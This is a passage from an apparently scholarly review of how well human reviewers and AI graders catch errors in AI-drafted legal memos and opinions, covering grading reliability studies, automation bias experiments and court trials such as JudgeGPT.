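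On average, the best method's first ten results included only about 55% of the relevant provisions, and its first fifty about 75%. That method already followed links between provisions, which helped only a little. A draft written from such results may lack the decisive rule. The figures come from one area of law and fairly small search models, so they do not measure the failure rate of the products that courts buy.

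A second AI system might not notice the gap. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of automatic grader on pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error. The graders had to score the flawed note below the correct one, which guessing would achieve half the time. They did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

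*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap when language models corrected lists of acceptable answers in a vocabulary task. Two smaller models caught most of the wrong answers the researchers had added, but only 10% and 15% of the omissions they had created by removing correct answers. The largest model caught 37.5% of the omissions, but also proposed an average of more than five unsupported additions to each list that was already complete. The legal equivalent would be a checker that finds more missing precedents but also suggests many irrelevant ones.

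Omissions are also harder to confirm once someone suspects them. *One note in three* (2026) audited commercial AI note-taking products using a panel of AI checkers from two model families. The panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A checker can look up whether a fact is in the transcript, but deciding whether the note should have included it takes judgment, as does deciding whether a legal memo should have discussed a particular case.

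This evidence is about AI checkers, and people may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. The automatic graders also improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods found about 37% of the notes with omissions and had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. A reviewer could do the same with the trial record, but there is no equivalent list of the precedents that neither side cited.

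### What is peculiar to law

Legal questions can have several defensible answers. *Caveat Lector* (2024) notes that lawyers may disagree about whether an AI system's statement is a hallucination or a new but possible argument. When a test fails, a programmer knows that the code or the test is wrong, but a judge who disagrees with a draft has to decide whether it is mistaken or whether another careful judge could have written it. This difficulty mostly affects the later checks, since a quotation is either exact or not.

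A court's reasons can also matter beyond the case. Schlegel argues in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem* that a lawyer's misuse of AI usually affects one case, whereas a judge's ruling sets precedent. An opinion that states a rule too broadly can decide the current case correctly but lead to the wrong result in a later one. The reviewer therefore has to check the wording of the reasons as well as the outcome.

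This applies to fewer rulings than Schlegel suggests. Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, notes that trial court rulings may persuade later courts but do not strictly bind them. Most appeals opinions are unpublished and don't bind later cases either. Nielsen and colleagues cite one count that put the unpublished share at about 86% in the federal appeals courts in 2024. The argument is strongest for published appeals opinions, where a faulty sentence can do the most damage, so courts have a reason to review those drafts more closely than routine orders.

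Opposing parties can also catch errors, but only in documents they can see. The losing side can read an opinion, look up its citations and appeal. But the losing side never sees the bench memo, so it cannot object that the memo misdescribed its argument or left out its best case. If the judge relies on the memo and writes a short ruling, the mistake may affect the result without appearing in the ruling.

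Lawyers' filings get more outside scrutiny than memos written inside a judge's chambers. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-written briefs, even though checking takes a lot of work, because the penalties for not checking are severe. But fake citations keep appearing, which shows that some lawyers skip the check anyway. The argument is even weaker for chambers memos, because no opponent can report an error and no court can punish it.

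However, legal drafts are easier to check than most prose in one respect, because lawyers cite their sources. A business report may cite no sources for its claims, while a legal memo normally cites a case or a page of the record for each important statement. The reviewer therefore knows where to look and can have software open the source. Citations help most with the first three checks and part of the fourth, and they make the quick, source-linked review of debt files possible.

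The parties' briefs also help with the fifth check. Two opposing lawyers have already searched for authority, and each had a reason to find what hurts the other. A reviewer can compare the draft with the losing side's brief and ask whether it addresses each argument and case there. This takes much less work than a fresh search. But the comparison fails when the losing side has no lawyer, did not respond or missed the point too. Both sides may also want a ruling in a case that is moot, and then neither has a reason to mention the mootness.

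### Does writing the opinion test the decision?

Some judges have an objection to AI drafts that better checking would not answer. They say that a judge finds out whether a decision is right by trying to write the reasons for it. When that attempt fails, American judges say "it won't write". Oldfather quotes Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, describing how judges read the briefs, study the record, decide and begin an opinion, then discover that they cannot justify the result in acceptable professional form.

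Richard Posner, whose mistaken draft as a clerk changed the result in *Sanders*, later wrote that reasoning that seems sound in the head can look half-baked on paper. He thought writing makes people more critical of their own arguments because they imagine how a reader will react. Beverley McLachlin, a former chief justice of Canada, described the same experience in her memoir. According to Slaw's *The Danger of AI in Decision Writing*, she usually began with a sense of the answer, but writing sometimes led her to a different one.

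If these judges are right, a judge carries out the sixth check by writing the opinion. An AI draft removes that check, and it may also remove the warning sign, because an AI system will usually produce a fluent opinion for whichever result the judge requests. Mixon (2026) similarly argues in *The brief on my desk is good* that good prose in lawyers' briefs used to be evidence of skill, because nobody could produce it without doing the thinking.

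McCormack (2026), in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, replies that judges stopped doing most of this writing themselves long ago. She is a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court, which began using Learned Hand in 2025. Like the Los Angeles court's spokesman, she compares AI drafts with those of clerks and staff attorneys. Kelley (2026), a California trial judge, answers McCormack in *Does the future of judging look like Billings Learned Hand*, maintaining that AI cannot replace human judgment and reasoning in written decisions.

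McCormack is right that many judges already edit more than they write. *How Should a Judge Be* (2016) calls them "editor judges", as opposed to "writer judges". But the comparison with clerks is incomplete, because when a clerk drafts, at least one person in chambers has tried to make the reasoning sound. Oldfather thinks that the benefit of writing goes to the writer, so a judge who delegates the draft misses it. He suspects that careful editing does not impose the same discipline, but he leaves the question open. *Sanders* suggests that reading can sometimes impose that discipline, since the justices changed their votes after reading an opinion that none of them had written.

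Another reply is that judges often decide cases legitimately without writing anything. Trial judges rule on evidence in seconds, and English judges have traditionally given their reasons aloud. Nine US states let their intermediate appeals courts decide appeals without a written explanation, according to *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*. Writing therefore cannot be essential to every sound decision, though it may improve some.

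Writing out reasons may also make some decisions worse. Oldfather reviews psychological experiments on "verbal overshadowing", in which people make poorer judgments when they have to put their reasons into words. He concludes that writing usually helps or does no harm, and that it helps most with technical legal analysis, such as reading a complicated statute. It may hurt when the decision depends on many facts and impressions that are hard to describe. He warns that the experiments took place in settings very different from a court. If he is right, a judge who uses an AI draft loses least in easy cases, where writing would not have changed the decision, and most on difficult questions of law.

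The evidence that writing changes decisions comes mainly from judges' own accounts. The judges do not say how often it happens, and they may remember the dramatic reversals better than the many opinions that came out as planned. A judge who still wants to test a decision by writing it out can write first and use AI afterwards. Colin Birss, a judge on the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, does this, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He finishes a judgment and then uploads it to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies and unclear passages. The chatbot is sometimes wrong, but Birss already knows the case well enough to tell. Writing first gives up most of the time that courts hope to save by having AI write the first draft.

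## How far lawyers agree on what a good analysis is

To calculate a reviewer's detection rate, someone must first decide which drafts are faulty. If experts disagree about that, a reviewer who "misses" a fault may only be agreeing with the experts who saw none. A test therefore shows less about the reviewer when experts disagree more.

Most of the measurements come from law exams, where several graders can mark the same script without seeing one another's grades.

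### How far apart the grades are

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews the research on grading written legal answers. The oldest study it covers dates from 1968, when 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The inter-rater reliability of a single professor's grades was .58, which means, roughly, that 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays that the professors agreed on. The rest came from differences in how strict the professors were and which essays they preferred.

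In a more recent German study by Hufeld, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. They had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. The pass mark is 4, so a gap of this size can separate a fail from a comfortable pass. Only 42% of the grades fell within one point of the script's average.

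Reviewers disagreed to a similar degree in *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a set of German legal tasks for testing AI systems. Three reviewers graded each of 45 case solutions without knowing who or what had written them, using a shared list of ten criteria, such as whether the writer had spotted the issues and applied the law to the facts. The reliability of a single reviewer was .63, and the highest and lowest scores for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

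Some of the variation in grades has little to do with legal judgment. Nagl cites studies in which longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon earned higher grades. Graders also move towards a grade they have already seen, so two graders who agree may not have judged independently.

### What averaging does

Although one professor in the 1968 study had a reliability of .58, the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96. Both figures are correct, and the Spearman-Brown formula connects them. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

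R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from treating each grade as the script's quality plus the grader's own error. If T is the variation in quality between scripts and E is the variation due to one grader's errors, the reliability of a single grade is r = T / (T + E). If graders' errors are independent and of similar size, generous and harsh errors partly cancel, and averaging k grades reduces the error variation to E / k. The reliability of the average is then T / (T + E / k), which is equivalent to the formula above.

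With r = .58, two graders give 1.16 / 1.58 = .73. Other numbers of graders give:

| Graders averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | .58 | .73 | .81 | .91 | .93 | .96 |

Adding a second and a third reviewer improves the result most. The formula also fits the German data. With r = .63, it predicts .84 for three reviewers, which is the value Nagl and colleagues measured.

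A claim that lawyers agree on quality therefore means little unless we know how many lawyers it is based on. Volokh's panel of ten retired judges could rank drafts quite consistently even if its members disagreed as much as the professors did. But one judge usually decides whether to sign a draft, so the single-grader figure is the relevant one for ordinary review.

The formula also shows why one expert's grades are a poor standard for judging a reviewer. If a reviewer's scores exactly matched the average across all qualified graders, they would still correlate with one professor's grades at only about .76, the square root of .58, because of that professor's own errors. An experimenter who treated those grades as the truth would wrongly conclude that the reviewer made many mistakes. The same reviewer's scores would correlate at about .98 with the average of all 17 professors' grades.

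### Where the grading rule runs out

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models each graded 15 answers to a mock bar exam. All of them had the question, the official grading regulation and a model answer. Most of the disagreement came from three answers to one question, a pattern that averages can hide.

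The regulation sets marks out of ten based on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer with good reasoning gets 7 or 8, and a correct answer with unusable reasoning gets 0 or 1. The disputed question was about when a change of company directors affects outsiders. In three answers, the candidates reached the correct conclusion from the general rule but did not cite the exception for people who act in good faith, which was decisive in the model answer. The regulation does not specify how serious such an omission is.

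One examiner gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. All three examiners accepted the conclusion and saw that the provision was missing, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. On the other 12 answers, the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of about 1.6 points.

Overall agreement among the examiners was .36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without the three disputed answers, it was .73. These figures are imprecise because there were only 15 answers, and the 95% interval for the .36 figure runs from slightly below zero to .71. Akarajaradwong and colleagues deliberately did not have the examiners practise grading together, because that would have hidden the differences they wanted to study.

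A reviewer of court drafts could easily face the same problem. Suppose a memo recommends the right result but omits the provision that best supports it. A judge could sign it after a small addition by the lenient examiners' standard, but the analysis has failed by the strict examiner's. If an experimenter deliberately leaves out such a provision to test reviewers, the measured detection rate will depend partly on which standard the answer key follows.

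The models were less divided than the examiners. On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three scored between that range and the strict examiner's scores. One small model came close to the strict examiner on two of the answers but not on the third. Three leading models studied in more detail reached an alpha of .77 with one another, about twice the examiners' alpha. They were more consistent partly because none of them applied the minority view, which the regulation also allows.

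### Can software do the grading?

A court could use an automatic grader, a language model that scores written work, on thousands of drafts because it costs little to run. Researchers usually validate these graders by comparing their scores with people's. In BenGER, the main automatic grader, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and the same ten criteria as the reviewers. Its scores correlated at .76 with the average of the three reviewers' scores. It was neither stricter nor more lenient than the reviewers overall, but its score for a typical solution differed from their average by 2.7 grade points.

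Nagl and colleagues also compared the automatic grader with an expert reference, the grade given by the person who wrote the case. For each of the five blind reviewers, they checked whether the automatic grader came at least as close to the expert's grade as the reviewer did. It did so for three of the five on answers written by people, which was enough to pass the test, but for none on answers written by AI systems.

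The sample was very small, with 15 AI-written answers and five reviewers, so even the pass on human-written answers is only a promising sign. But all six models the team tried as graders did worse on the AI-written answers. This is a serious problem for a court that wants software to check AI drafts, because a grader validated on the work of students or clerks may be much less accurate on those drafts.

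In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) found that an automatic grader badly misjudged AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam. They gave three AI systems the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates write a judgment on a given set of facts, so the task is closer to drafting an opinion than a law school essay is. The official examining committee graded the three judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis.

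| AI system that wrote the judgment | Total (of 100): committee / GPT-4o | Legal provisions (of 30): committee / GPT-4o | Language (of 10): committee / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 / 88 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 / 90 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 / 85 | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 |

The committee failed all three judgments. All three cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and GPT-4.1's judgment also analysed a legal problem that the facts did not raise. GPT-4o gave each judgment nearly full marks for the use of legal provisions. For the two stronger systems, its marks were close to the committee's on language but far too high on substance. Its highest and lowest totals were only five points apart, compared with 29 for the committee.

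The study tested only one grader, now an old model, on three texts, so it cannot establish how well current graders perform. It does show that a grader given the right answer can still miss a draft's departures from it. The polish of the judgments also affected people. Karp and colleagues report that the committee at first had the impression that the judgments were legally valid, and found the errors only on closer reading.

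### Criteria written for the task

Graders agree more when they have a rubric that lists what a good answer to the particular question should contain, often with points for each item. In one German mock exam that Nagl reviews, the spread between graders was 5.25 points in a group without such a rubric and 2.94 in a group with one.

Rubrics usually help automatic graders too. On four US law school finals with 205 student scripts, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professors' at between .66 and .80 with only a simple prompt, and at between .78 and .93 with the professor's rubric. The researchers examined the largest remaining differences and found mistakes by the professor as well as by the model. On German exams, adding a grading scheme and a model solution raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders considerably but lowered GPT-5.1's. Nagl still considers a task-specific rubric the strongest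 way to make automatic grades agree with human ones. Nagl develops rubric-based graders and says that this may bias the review.

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers said they split it into separate assertions, check each for accuracy and relevance, and then look for important omissions. The team, from the legal-technology company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services, built software that splits answers in this way. When lawyers used the split answers, their agreement on correctness rose from .77 to .88.

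The software was less successful when it graded answers itself. Its relevance scores, which also penalised omissions, correlated with lawyers' scores at only .37 on the company's contract questions and .35 on a public set. Enguehard and colleagues found that it still did better than the other automatic methods they tried. Splitting a draft into pieces helps organise the check of what it contains, but does not reveal a missing precedent.

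A rubric can list that precedent if its author knows it matters. The author can realistically know this for repetitive work like the Los Angeles debt cases, but for an unusual appeal, the author must first do much of the legal analysis. For one Chinese set of legal tasks, experts spent about three hours on each item, including its rubric.

Rubrics can also penalise a sound answer that takes a different route. Under German exam law, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, even if it differs from the model solution, but may give it fewer points if the argument is weak. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders for legal work make this distinction. A court would need to know whether they do, because a checker that treats every departure from its reference answer as a fault would lead reviewers to reject sound drafts.

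### Choosing the better of two

Lawyers may find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. In JudgmentBench, another study in Nagl's review, practising attorneys assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted the AI systems to write at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The attorneys' judgments correlated with that order at .91 when they compared answers in pairs, but at only .15 when they scored answers against rubrics.

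This is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks, because the researchers had created the quality levels artificially, and a better answer was better in every respect. Real drafts can be harder to compare. One memo may find the controlling case but misread the record, while another gets the record right but misses the case. The rubrics in the study may also have been poor, since nobody had checked them against graded answers. An automatic grader also did better with pairs, but its correlation with the attorneys' rankings rose only from .20 to .38.

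Comparing memos is useful to a court choosing between two drafting tools. It is less useful to a judge with one memo on her desk, because the better of two memos may still be unfit to sign, and a preference for one doesn't identify what she needs to correct.

### Agreement and correctness

Graders can agree perfectly and all be wrong. If an automatic grader gives every draft three points too many, its scores correlate perfectly with the correct ones, yet it passes drafts that should fail. Ten graders who learned the same outdated rule will all reward it. The Spearman-Brown formula can't be used to detect such shared errors, because it assumes that graders' errors are independent, and averaging scores does not remove them. Language models trained on similar text may share many errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

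Human ratings can be unreliable too. For *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) recruited legal experts to rate section headings from US Supreme Court briefs, to validate an automatic grader. The experts often disagreed, and some gave reasons so generic that the team suspected them of using AI. A team member then assessed all the ratings and found the automatic grader more reliable than the experts. That may be right, but it relies on one person's judgment to settle the experts' disagreement, and that person had helped design the study.

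Disagreement among experts matters much less for faults that anyone can look up, such as an invented case or an altered quotation, because an experimenter can measure whether reviewers catch them without asking a panel. For a debatable omission or a weak argument, the opinions of several experts are usually the only standard available, and a test has to allow for more than one acceptable verdict.

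### From exam scripts to court memos

Qualified lawyers who read the same analysis can disagree widely about its overall quality, even with a model solution in front of them. Nagl does not claim that findings about exams carry over to other legal work, but this one probably does. It would be surprising if judges did not disagree too, particularly on unsettled questions, where nobody has a model solution. The little evidence from courts is consistent with this. In the Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, two lawyers agreed on only 73.0% of their comparisons.

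The exact figures are much less likely to carry over, because reliability depends on how much the work varies as well as on the graders. Exam scripts may range from excellent to very poor, while drafts from good law clerks, or from a single AI system, may be more alike. If the graders' errors stayed the same as in the 1968 study but the variance in quality between drafts were half as large, reliability would fall from .58 to 29 / (29 + 42), or about .41.

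In other ways, a judge is better placed than an exam grader. A grader chooses a number on a long scale, while a judge mainly decides whether a draft needs changes before it goes out. Two judges who would give a memo 9 and 13 points might both sign it. A judge can also ask a clerk about a doubtful passage, reread the briefs and take longer over a difficult case. None of the exam studies tested that kind of review.

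Exam results also show almost nothing about how well reviewers check a draft against the record. The facts in an exam are short and fixed, so a grader never has to find out whether a witness said something else many pages later. The results are most informative about how reviewers judge omissions, reasoning and the choice of result, which are also the hardest parts of a draft to check with software.

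## Whether reviewers catch the mistakes in AI output

A fault does harm if the reviewer misses it, even if every lawyer would call it serious. An AI draft may make faults harder to notice, because people sometimes trust a computer's output too readily or look only where it directs them. Researchers have begun to test this on legal work, mostly with law students. The largest trial with judges measured how many cases they resolved and how well their opinions read, but these measures provide much less information about whether the judges caught mistakes.

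### Following wrong advice and missing what the system omits

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the system did not point it out, as when a pilot misses a failing engine because no alarm sounded, although the gauges showed the trouble.

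A judge reviewing an AI-drafted memo may sign a sentence that misstates a precedent. She may also never ask whether the case is moot, because the same memo did not raise the question.

Researchers documented automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, long before language models existed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite early research in aviation and later work on medicine, hiring and public administration. Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't prove that someone relied too much on a system without knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions that is unknown.

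Experts can also trust a system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not perform better on average when they saw them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. Two opinions that rest on the same evidence confirm each other less than independent ones would. A judge should therefore be cautious when an AI draft agrees with her, since both may have got the idea from the same brief.

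### How experiments measure it

To show automation bias, an experiment needs an answer key and a comparison group that does the same task without the AI system, because reviewers might have missed the same faults on their own. Suppose an AI system gets 100 questions wrong. If unaided reviewers answer 80 of them correctly, but reviewers who have seen the system's answers get only 50 right, the wrong advice has led to 30 more errors.

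Average accuracy can hide this cost. Let a be the share of questions that the system gets right. Let c be the aided reviewers' accuracy on those questions, and w their accuracy on the questions the system gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is

A = a × c + (1 − a) × w

Suppose an AI system answers 90% of questions correctly, and reviewers who see its answers are right on 95% of those questions but only 50% of the rest. Their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 90.5%. If reviewers without the system score 80% on both kinds of question, the system raises their average accuracy by more than ten points, even though it lowers their accuracy from 80% to 50% on the questions it gets wrong. With these figures, the system would lower average accuracy only if it were right less than two-thirds of the time.

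Experimenters can also show everyone the same output and change only the label, so that some reviewers think a person produced it and others think a machine did. To test for errors of omission, they can remove something important from the output and see whether reviewers notice.

### What a busy court missed without AI

Worledge and colleagues, who built the assistant for debt cases in Los Angeles, first audited how well the court had reviewed such cases without it. The audit covered 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which companies that buy old debts had won default judgments. Three law students, trained by a lawyer on the team, independently checked each case against seven requirements, and the majority view was treated as the correct answer.

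The audit found that:

- 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late or a missing essential document;
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded;
- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

The team estimates that Los Angeles alone may issue more than a thousand erroneous judgments of this kind a year. The students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes, by the team's estimate, which is based on the number of weekly requests and the attorney hours available. Judges at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were similarly rushed and signed decisions without time to read the files.

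The court had granted every judgment in the audit, so these percentages don't measure how often it catches defects. But the team had drawn about half the cases from requests for judgment, without regard to the outcome. Six of those requests had defects that should have led the court to refuse judgment, and it rejected none of them on the audited requirements. The chance of missing all six would be about 0.4% if the court caught 60% of such defects, and about 9% if it caught a third. Its detection rate for major defects was therefore probably low, but six cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

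The answer key is not perfect either. Pairs of students agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement, so a few of the errors may be debatable. All the defects were in the plaintiffs' filings, and no AI system had prepared or checked those filings for the court. The audit is a useful baseline because it shows that hurried human reviewers miss many defects even without an AI recommendation to defer to.

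### Law students with and without an assistant

To test whether the assistant helped, the team then recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the requirements they had not reached as satisfied, so any defects in those requirements were passed. The results cover 204 case reviews with the assistant and 204 without it.

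Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. Their confidence rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

This gain in accuracy does not mean that they caught more defects of every kind. One requirement concerned the debtor's address, which the plaintiff had to state and support with a sworn declaration. The published rates imply these results:

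| Address requirement | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over 204 reviews | 85% | 92% |
| Defects caught, out of 19 | 13 (.68) | 12 (.63) |
| Sound filings wrongly rejected | about 25 | about 9 |

Accuracy improved only because the students made fewer mistaken objections. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might wrongly assume that they had become better at finding bad addresses. The detection rate fell slightly, but with only 19 defects, each rate has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points, so the fall is no evidence that the assistant made detection worse.

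Students did seem to catch some other defects more often with the assistant. When the amount in the request for judgment exceeded the amount in the original complaint, they caught the defect 11 of 18 times without the assistant and 17 of 18 times with it, though Worledge and colleagues caution that the difference comes from one or two cases. Across all the requirements, the figures add up to about 67 of 89 defects caught without the assistant and 75 of 89 with it.

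Those rates describe defects in the filings. To study automation bias, the team looked separately at the assistant's wrong recommendations. Students using the assistant rejected most of these but accepted some in cases that unaided students had decided correctly. This happened in only a few cases for each requirement, and the correct recommendations that students followed more than made up for it.

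Some students also overruled the assistant when it was right. Based on the accuracy figures, the assistant alone would have made about 104 errors across the seven requirements, and the students using it made about 90. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, fewer than 52 of those remained, so more than 30 of the students' 90 errors must have come from rejecting correct recommendations.

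These results are encouraging for questions that reviewers can settle with a quotation from the file. The students had a checklist and more time than court staff, but they were new to the task. Worledge and colleagues note that people may rely on the assistant differently after weeks or months of use, and plan a year-long study with the court.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about AI-drafted opinions, because the students had a checklist of what to look for and did not have to decide whether a precedent was missing or an argument was sound.

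### A trial with 1,559 judges

The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT tested AI on working judges. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Six lectures on using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | A general course on technology and law |
| 182 | No | The same general course |

The first group was so large because many judges wanted the tool and the training that came with it, and Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy asked the researchers to include more of them.

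JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now old, and used retrieval-augmented generation with about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes. Lecturers repeatedly told judges to verify what it wrote. Compared with the control group, judges who attended the lectures logged in about 56 more times and sent about 212 more prompts. Judges who had access but took only the general course logged in about 10 more times and sent about 25 more prompts.

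Court records gave the number of resolved cases for each district, not for each judge, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges who had been assigned to the tool and its training in March 2024. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, they estimate that the programme led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, 6.3% above the average.

That is a large effect. If the trained judges produced all of it, each would have had to resolve roughly 30% more cases. The comparison between districts is also less reliable than the one between randomly assigned judges, because a district's share probably depended on how many of its judges had enrolled as well as on chance. The researchers found that districts with higher and lower shares had been similar beforehand, which eases this concern.

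Faster work could have led to more mistakes, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. They could count only appeals that went to other judges within the trial courts. A rise of 20 percentage points in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a change of less than 1%.

To measure writing quality, the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses. A GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the programme began, grading them on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the tool and its training, and in 42% for the control group.

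Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked the grader by each comparing 90 pairs of opinions, without knowing which opinion was the later one. Their combined assessments matched the grader's 70.6% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other. When both lawyers preferred the same opinion, the match rose to 75.9%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The grader therefore seems to measure something that lawyers also recognise as quality, though not very precisely.

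### Why appeals and text scores do not count errors caught

These results make it less likely that the tool caused a large, visible decline in the judges' work, but they do not show that the judges caught its mistakes.

Litigants appeal only if they object to the result, can afford to continue and expect to gain something. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 decisions come from judges who use an AI tool, and ten of those (5%) contain a serious error that the judge missed. If one of the ten errors leads to an appeal, the appeal rate rises by one per 1,000 decisions, and the other nine errors don't show up in the appeal figures.

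The appeal rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to accuracy. It would tend to fall if the extra cases that judges resolved were simple. A more persuasive opinion might also convince the losing side not to appeal, even if the opinion is wrong. Reversals would be more informative, but higher courts may take years to decide enough appeals.

A grader that scores only the text of an opinion, without seeing the record, cannot tell whether a witness said what the opinion reports. An automatic grader may also reward fluent prose, as GPT-4o apparently did with the Polish exam judgments.

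Even a real improvement in the opinions could mean that the AI system wrote good drafts, that the judge corrected bad ones, or that the judge used the tool only to improve her own prose. To tell which happened, researchers would have to compare the AI's text with the version the judge signed and know which parts of the AI's text were wrong. The conversations that JudgeGPT stored might make this comparison possible.

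It is also unclear how many AI drafts these judges had to review. Opinions from judges with access to the tool contained more text that detection software classified as AI-generated. But for the group with the special training, one of the statistical tests could not rule out that the tool had no effect on the amount of such text. Since the training had steered judges towards editing and summarising, many of them may have been checking mostly changes to their own writing.

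### Does it matter that a machine made the mistake?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested experts on deliberate errors, although the experts were teachers rather than lawyers. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a provisional score of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair score was 8, while the others saw one with a single correct answer, for which the fair score was 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked the teacher for a score.

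When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were, on average, 1.38 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had graded the work, and 1.58 points from it if they thought an AI system had. The raw difference is about 14%, and it rises to 22%, or 0.30 points, after adjusting for differences between the teachers and between counties. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

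The provisional score seems to have mattered more than the label. Even teachers who thought a colleague had given the provisional score ended up well over a point away from a fair score, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. This is consistent with anchoring. An AI draft may similarly mislead a judge who has no special trust in AI, simply because she reads it first.

Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the AI effect to teachers seeing the system as competent. That explanation is doubtful because the teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both situations, and they gave these ratings only after scoring the exercise.

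Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who were confident with technology deferred more to the harsh AI score than to the same score from a colleague. There was no clear effect among teachers who were older or less confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain. At most, this is a reason not to assume that the judges most enthusiastic about AI will review its output most carefully.

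Judges, too, may respond differently to harsh and generous errors. A judge might see a draft that recommends dismissing a claim as rigorous but be suspicious of one that recommends a large award. The experiment is a reason to test this but does not show that it happens. Teachers saw one wrong number and a list that revealed the right answer. A judge reading a wrong argument has no such list, which probably makes the error harder to catch, although she may also read more carefully because more is at stake.

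### Good summaries and good highlighting

A tool may affect how people read even when it makes no mistakes. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this from early 2022 with 206 students from nine US law schools. The students read three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the full text, both or neither. The highlighting was darker on the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

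Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% less time than students without AI, who took just over 22 minutes. The summary alone saved no time. Adding the summary to the highlighting seemed to reduce the benefit, but the evidence for this was weak. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

The result gives some support to tools that keep the original document in front of the reader. Highlighting could draw readers' attention away from unmarked text and make them more likely to miss something there. But in a parallel study with the same students, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change how the students divided their time between the sections of a complaint.

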